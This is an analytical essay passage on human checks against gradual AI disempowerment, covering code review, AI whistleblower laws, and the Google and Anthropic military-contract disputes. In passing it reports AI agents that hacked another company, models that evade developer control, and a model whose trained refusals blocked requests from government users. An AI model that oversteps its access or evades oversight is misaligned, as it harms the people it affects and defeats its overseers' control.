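Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development. This is only weak reassurance about programmers. The study covered chatbot conversations, not long sessions with a coding agent. Also, under its definitions, help with technical tasks does not reduce the user's control over their actions, and losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately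 or to live by their values. A programmer who approved a thousand changes unread and gradually forgot how to check them might therefore not count as disempowered.

### One careful reviewer

Suppose ten programmers review one another's changes. Nine of them skim, and each catches 20% of the serious mistakes in the changes they review. The tenth reads closely and catches 80%. If all ten review the same number of changes, the team catches 26% of the mistakes, compared with 20% if everyone skimmed. But close reading takes her four times as long as skimming. If each change goes to whoever is free next, she reviews only about one in 37, and the team catches less than 22%.

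This can happen without anyone overruling or dismissing her. Her colleagues may not even notice, especially if they can choose their own reviewers and want their work merged quickly. A manager who counts merged pull requests will see that changes take longer when she reviews them. As long as the revert rate stays flat, he will have little evidence that the extra time is worth it.

She could have more influence if the team required her approval for the few files where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those that handle payments. Her colleagues could go on skimming the rest. The team could also follow the advice of He and colleagues, who recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

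A programmer who works with an agent would probably do better to study its plans than to inspect every command, since her attention will fade after the first few dozen. Her refusals could also affect more than her own work. Some of the 52 cases that Anthropic used to test its classifier were actions that employees had refused to allow, and it tuned part of the classifier on them. A few attentive employees thus helped decide what the software blocks for everyone else, but only because Anthropic had recorded their refusals and chose to use them.

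## Whistleblowers at AI companies

Whistleblowing is a partial exception to the argument that individual resistance fails because someone else will do the job. A programmer who rejects a dangerous command stops only that command, and a company can replace a slow reviewer with a faster one. But if an employee tells the authorities about a danger her company is hiding, the regulator will still know about it after the company dismisses her.

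Since 2024, staff at AI companies have won changes to their contracts through public warnings, and lawmakers have begun to write protections for whistleblowers. There is much less evidence that the warnings changed the AI systems those companies built.

### What a disclosure needs

A whistleblower usually needs four things: a fact outsiders don't know, a standard that the fact shows her employer has breached, someone with the power to act on it, and protection from her employer. Suppose a factory chemist finds that her company has falsified its wastewater tests. The real results are secret, the law limits what the factory may release into the river, the environment agency can close the factory, and a statute forbids the company to fire her. If the law set no limit, she could still embarrass the company, but the agency would have nothing to enforce.

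Even a well-documented fact may be ignored. Kenny (2023), in *Constructing unknowers, destroying whistleblowers*, argues that organisations keep inconvenient knowledge from spreading by punishing and discrediting the people who voice it. Retaliation hurts the whistleblower and warns her colleagues, many of whom may have seen the same thing and kept quiet.

On the other hand, it takes only one person to reveal a secret. If n people know it and each has an independent chance p of disclosing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

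1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of speaking | Each has a 10% chance of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% |

Legal protection can therefore make disclosure much more likely even if most people still stay silent. Automation makes it less likely. If AI replaces eight of the ten people who would have known, the chance of a disclosure falls from 40% to 10%, even though the remaining two are each as willing to speak up as before. In practice, colleagues also influence one another, so one dismissal may frighten all ten, and one person who speaks safely may encourage the rest.

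### How often it works and what it costs

The best-known evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

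Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed about 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But the sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show what share of whistleblowers succeed.

The political scientist C. Fred Alford interviewed several dozen whistleblowers for *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001). Many had lost their careers, and some had also lost their homes and marriages. He met many of them through a support group, and people whose disclosures had gone well would have had little reason to join it, so his interviews are better evidence of how bad the consequences can be than of how common they are.

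Kenny's examples from national security show how much the results of whistleblowing can vary. Katharine Gun, a British intelligence employee, tried to stop the invasion of Iraq by revealing an American and British attempt to manipulate support for it at the United Nations. Her disclosure led to a formal investigation and several resignations, but her government was determined to invade, and the invasion went ahead. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance led to new American privacy legislation. They gave legislators evidence about a programme that was still running and that they could regulate.

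### A refusal to sign and an open letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

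Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI worked partly because nobody else could sign it away for him, even though the company could have hired another researcher. It also worked partly because OpenAI gave up little by dropping the terms, suffering some embarrassment but losing no product. His refusal also helped many others, because the reversal benefited people who had already signed.

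In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

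California has since required some of this by law. The letter plausibly influenced the statute, but this is hard to prove because the statute's opening findings mention the governor's expert report on frontier AI and testimony at hearings, but not the letter. OpenAI kept releasing more capable models. The signatories won the freedom to warn that they had asked for, but it gave them no say over what the company trained or sold.

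### A dismissal and a resignation in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, present the case as an example of how hard retaliation is to prove.

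The timing of her firing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an unrelated complaint that happened to reach a decision that month. To tell which, outsiders would need the complaint, the investigation file and the messages between the managers who decided, and OpenAI holds most of that material. A company can fire someone for a good reason and still launch a dangerous product, so the reason for her firing doesn't settle whether her objections were sound.

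Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that September and wrote in a public thread on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), his resignation added to the pressure on lawmakers, as did calls from the heads of several AI companies for slower development. President Trump dismissed those calls and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

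Nobody can separate Coxon's influence from that of other events. Legislators had already introduced bills in July, and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, over the summer. His warning was also a judgement about the future, whereas an ordinary disclosure reveals a hidden fact that a regulator can check. People may take such a judgement more seriously from someone who has given up a job over it, but even an official who fully agreed would not know which document to request.

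### What California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was among the first laws to protect whistleblowers at AI companies specifically. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent such disclosures.

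California's AI law defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a lobbyist or an accountant probably would not, even if she had seen a highly damaging document. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

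The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

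- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition suits sudden disasters. An employee who feared that an AI agent would break out of a test and attack a power grid could have a strong claim before any attack happened. But if a model contributed to one death at each of a thousand hospitals, in separate incidents, the deaths would total twenty times the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. A fall in the value of a company's shares also doesn't count as property damage.

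She may also report a violation of the transparency rules in the same statute, without having to show a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A materially false statement about whether the company follows its framework is a violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

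California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not protect disclosures to the press. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights, but finds its protections inadequate overall.

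An employee who sues must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. That rule would help in a dispute like the one over the OpenAI executive only if the employee held a covered job and made a covered disclosure. Concerns about child safety in a consumer product would rarely involve a single incident on the scale the law requires.

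Winning a lawsuit can protect the employee without changing the company's conduct. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Employees who are not covered keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

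### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would reach many more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and almost any employer engaged in commerce, so it would apply to a bank that uses AI as well as to the company that built the AI. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025.

The bill would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a security flaw that could let others steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the danger to come from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government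 employees, and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

She could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists. If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, go to federal court. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

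Employers could not make an employee waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. This addresses the industry's alleged use of severance and nondisclosure agreements to deter people from speaking, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes. The bill does not mention equity, which can be worth far more than a salary. A court might treat the cancellation of a former employee's shares as retaliation, but someone in Kokotajlo's position would have to decide whether to speak before knowing whether it would. The bill also offers no reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), although the fraud research suggests that rewards bring more employees forward.

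Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed almost identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

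Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's protections. It would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its authors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Its effect on SB 53 would depend on the final wording.

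### Protection in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They can go to their employer or directly to the authorities. They can also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive comes closer than either American text to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

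An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must prove it had another justification. The directive defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it, but there must still be a rule. The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so for now employees can use the protection mainly to report banned practices, breaches by companies that supply general-purpose models, and failures to meet transparency requirements.

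### One report, three sets of rules

Suppose an analyst at Alder, the imaginary pump maker, reports that an AI system now makes most of the company's strategic decisions and that nobody can explain them. She has minutes showing that the directors accepted 58 of the system's last 60 recommendations unchanged. When she asked why the system had recommended closing a profitable plant, no one could tell her.

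SB 53 would not protect her report because Alder doesn't train frontier models. If she worked for a company that did, she would still need a job that involved critical safety incidents. Even then, her report would not describe a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition mentions "no meaningful human oversight" only in connection with cyberattacks and serious crimes. It also covers systems that evade human control, but the directors gave this system its control.

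The federal bill would cover her at either company, but she would have trouble being as "specific" as it requires. She could say that a company nobody understands might eventually do something terrible, but not what, to whom or how. No federal law requires directors to understand the advice they accept, although investors might have a claim if the company had misled them about who was running it.

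To be protected by the EU's whistleblower directive, a whistleblower would need to report a breach of the AI Act or another EU law that the directive covers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and the management of workers but not business strategy. She would have a better case at a company that trains the most powerful models. Such companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, and she could argue that unexplained AI control of the company was one of them.

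One additional fact could change the result. The table gives a reading of the texts, and a court might disagree.

| What the analyst adds | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No protection | Probably none | Probably none |
| Alder's system cancelled safety tests on pumps for hospitals, and managers ignored the danger | No protection, as Alder is not a frontier developer | Probably protected | Probably protected, under product safety law |
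| Alder's system rejects job applicants over fifty | No protection, for the same reason | Probably protected, as a breach of federal law | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| She works for a large frontier developer, which falsely claims to follow the human review in its safety framework | Protected, if her job is a covered one | Protected if the false claim breaks a federal law | Possibly protected, if it breaches a duty under the AI Act |

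At Alder, she would be protected for reporting the cancelled tests or the discrimination. A regulator could make Alder restore the tests or change its hiring without asking who decides which plants to close. The company might then correct those two faults and leave the system in charge of everything else.

### When there is nothing to expose

Gradual disempowerment may happen without secrecy, because many companies, including Anthropic, publish how much they have automated. It may also happen without anyone breaking the law, since laws rarely require that people, rather than AI, make a company's decisions. There may be no culprit either. A prosecutor who read every email at Alder might find only people who had each done something reasonable. Kenny's account of whistleblowing assumes that someone in authority benefits from what others don't know, but in this case the directors might know no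 more than anyone else.

Legislators could protect reports of any loss of human control, but they have good reasons to require that protected reports be about something more specific. Companies have to be able to make unpopular decisions, and a law that protected every complaint about automation could turn ordinary disagreements over strategy into lawsuits. Regulators would also receive thousands of reports they had no power to act on. The analyst's report is about how companies should be run, and a legislature is better placed to decide that than an official who receives whistleblowers' reports.

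### What insiders could still show

Insiders can reveal important details that stay hidden even when a practice is public. Cigna's customers could have known that doctors signed its claim denials, but only insiders could show how little time the doctors spent on each one.

The same kind of evidence would help settle whether gradual disempowerment is happening. An employee could supply the figures Boudreaux suggests watching, such as how often managers override an AI system's recommendations. She might also have the results of a test in which staff failed to explain decisions they had approved. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that would embarrass them.

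An insider could also reveal that a company was paying lobbyists to weaken human oversight while publicly supporting it. This would be newsworthy even if every payment were legal. Records of ignored warnings are also useful because they show what managers knew and when, as a compliance officer's emails did in the Robodebt inquiry.

Legislators can make disclosures like these more powerful by requiring companies to report the relevant facts. Once a company has a legal duty to describe how much its AI systems decide, a false description is a breach that an employee who knows the truth can report. SB 53 already creates such a duty for safety frameworks. According to Lau and colleagues, the reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. An engineer who knew that her company had understated the AI systems'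 role could then compare the reported figure with the true one, without having to argue about the future of humanity.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that WLRN describes, would similarly require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut down their systems. If a company's shutdown procedure failed in a test, an employee could report the failure without proving that anyone would ever need it to work.

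The public might still not learn what a whistleblower reports. Reports by covered employees under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and sources, but it also keeps the evidence from researchers and voters. The Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the governor or federal authorities, and must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. If an official reads a report and does nothing, the employee can go to a newspaper, but SB 53 no longer protects her if she does.

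## Refusing military work: Google's staff in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Some people in the AI industry have tried to limit how armies use AI by refusing to supply it. Unlike whistleblowers, they have no secret to disclose, so the effect of refusing depends largely on how soon the customer can find another supplier. In 2018, Google's staff persuaded the company to give up a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on two limits to the military's use of its AI model, Claude. The military found other suppliers both times, but Anthropic's refusal started a legal fight that was still going on in late November.

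### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project's software used machine learning to find and label objects such as vehicles, so analysts knew where to look. Google helped develop it under a contract that most of its employees first heard about in early 2018. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses.

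Many employees were not reassured. They wrote a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with lethal tasks. They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 3,000 had signed the letter by early April, and about a dozen employees resigned that spring. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

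Google could easily have done the work without the dozen employees who left. The signatories probably had influence because machine-learning engineers were scarce and rival companies were eager to hire them, so managers had to worry that more would leave.

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI principles. He promised that Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. This was less than the staff had asked for. The principles might not even have ruled out Maven, since software that labels vehicles in a video is not itself a weapon. But that October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with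 the principles.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military, had taken over Google's part by December 2019, according to press reports at the time. Any gap therefore lasted less than a year, and there may have been none, because Google worked until its contract ended and the Pentagon had months of notice. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a much larger system built on Maven.

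Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, until February 2025, when the company published new principles that no longer listed things it would not build. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the change by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Staff had won the pledge in 2018, but managers could change it without their agreement. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google, on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress.

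### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic was not among the eight, although in June 2024 it had been the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it was one of four companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* traces the dispute to negotiations over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for everything the law allowed. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

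Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each exception. The company considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough to control them, so it could still agree to that use later. It also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected any government mission.

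In late February, Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline of Friday the 27th to give way. If it did not, he said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires, or declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", TechRadar reported.

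The Pentagon argues that elected governments and their officers should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Hegseth told Congress that Amodei shouldn't have "sole decision-making over what we do", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same argument in more measured terms. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, commanders can't be sure the system will work.

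Anthropic answered that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad categories of use. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both categories are much broader than fully autonomous weapons.

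### The government's response

On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all dealings with it and could restrict only their use of Claude on Pentagon work.

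The formal letters, dated 3 March, invoked two separate laws. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and on 9 March it did.

Harris and Cho write that some defence contractors stopped using Claude, while others waited to see what would happen. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has assessed that figure. The Pentagon contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $14 billion a year in February. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of the total. By May, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. On 19 November, while the designation was still in force, it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares.

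The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. On 28 February, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic also released new models that spring, so the publicity's share of the later growth is hard to determine, but the refusal did not ruin the company. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist, but that is much less likely when a company turns away a customer that accounts for a tiny part of its sales.

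### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The agreement allows the military to use OpenAI's models on classified systems for "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) nevertheless states that the company will not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

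The published wording on weapons is weaker than that list suggests. It forbids the military to let the AI direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. If officials decided that a weapon needed no human control, the clause would not obviously stop them. OpenAI says that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The contract does cite the January 2023 version of the directive, but the standard in that version is still vague.

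OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the technology. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. Restricting models to the cloud is a more concrete safeguard than the contract's wording, though a model in the cloud could still help people choose targets.

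On 2 March, after criticism of the deal, OpenAI announced an additional clause barring deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal. One possible reason, judging by the published terms, is that the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's terms without conceding that a company may rule out something the law allows. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses and then spelled out what it and the Pentagon took the law to forbid, while Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to apply even to lawful uses. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same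 terms to every AI company.

### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic and temporarily blocked both the President's order and one of the designations. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

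On 27 August she permanently struck down that designation, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She based this partly on contradictions in the government's actions. Days before calling the company a threat to national security, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. Officials were also still discussing how they might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software.

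In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

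On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied mainly on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had already stopped the model from doing some things government users asked for. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

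Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports two facts that weaken the majority's case. Anthropic had since fixed the problems behind Claude's refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use.

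Still, the majority identified a difference between this refusal and Google's. The Pentagon knew what it was losing when Google let its contract lapse, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks stays in use, and an officer may find out what it will refuse only in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon could reduce that risk without barring contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. It could test the model thoroughly or choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do.

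On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But courts of appeal rehear few cases this way, so his prediction is far from certain. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

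### How long replacement took

The Pentagon had a signed agreement with OpenAI on the day of the deadline, and within nine weeks it had agreements with eight companies for classified work. Moving the work off Claude took longer. The military was still using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 20 November, nearly nine months after the deadline, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities". It is unclear when in between the switch happened.

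| | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they refused | Renewing a contract to analyse drone footage | Letting the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
| Who refused | Thousands of staff, and then management | The company, under its chief executive |
| Who took over | Palantir | OpenAI, xAI, Google and others |
| Time to replace | Less than a year | Same day for a new agreement, under nine months for the switch |
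| Interruption to the work | Possibly none | None reported |
| Cost to the refuser | The contract and any follow-up work | A contract worth up to $200 million, exclusion from Pentagon work, and other losses it puts in the billions |
| What changed | A weapons pledge that lasted until 2025 | Possibly the limits in OpenAI's contract; two conflicting court rulings |

In the formula for expected delay, τ is the time it takes to find a replacement, and the formula assumes that work stops during that time. Google and Anthropic both kept working through the handover, so the Pentagon could replace them without a pause. Anthropic had promised a smooth transition because it did not want to endanger troops. A refuser who cares about the people relying on the work may therefore give up much of their power to delay it.

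The effect on the two uses Anthropic refused is harder to measure. Anthropic said its exceptions had not affected any mission, and OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If both are right, there was little such work to delay in February 2026. The refusal was about what the military might do later with better models.

### Whether the work simply moved elsewhere

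The evidence is strong that refusing to work on Maven achieved little. The software survived and grew, another company earned the money, and Google eventually dropped its pledge and returned to classified work. The staff kept Google out of the project for years, which may have mattered to them morally, but there is no evidence that the military analysed less drone footage as a result.

Anthropic's refusal may have somewhat harmed its own cause. Before 2026, a company that refused a contract term risked losing the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it also risks a designation that keeps its products out of other companies' work for the Pentagon. Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or face that risk. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported a rehearing in a brief, according to MeriTalk's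 *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Smaller companies would be especially vulnerable, because few could lose government work and still grow as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's refusal also seems to have affected the terms on which others took over. OpenAI published its limits the day after Anthropic's deadline, compared them with Anthropic's, and strengthened the surveillance clause two days later. Users had reportedly been uninstalling ChatGPT in protest at the deal. OpenAI might have asked for similar limits anyway, since it says several AI companies share them. But without the dispute, it would have had less reason to explain them in public, and fewer people would have noticed gaps in them.

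The terms of the other companies' agreements would be a better test. If all eight contain a surveillance clause like OpenAI's, Anthropic's refusal may have helped create a norm that now binds its competitors. If they have no such clause, the Pentagon can give the work OpenAI won't do to another company. Axios reports only that the May agreements allow "lawful operational use".

The dispute may also have influenced Congress, though this is harder to show. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for military AI as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and would bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Legislators had introduced several bills on military AI in the preceding weeks, a few months after Anthropic's refusal became front-page news. However,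 many of the committee's rules are based on a Pentagon directive from 2023, and a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions dates from the same year.

The committee's text would also give Anthropic less than it asked for. It urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The text had not become law by late November. The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed in July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. If the rules pass, they will bind the Pentagon whichever company supplies its AI, which neither Google's pledge nor Anthropic's contract terms could do.

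Replacing Anthropic was also harder for the government than replacing Google. The Pentagon had to negotiate with several companies during a war and defend itself in two courts. It also still wanted Anthropic's Mythos, which Michael in May called "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and fix weaknesses in software. Other companies could supply a general-purpose model, but the government kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos even after labelling the company a risk. That gave Anthropic some leverage, though only until a competitor built something as good.

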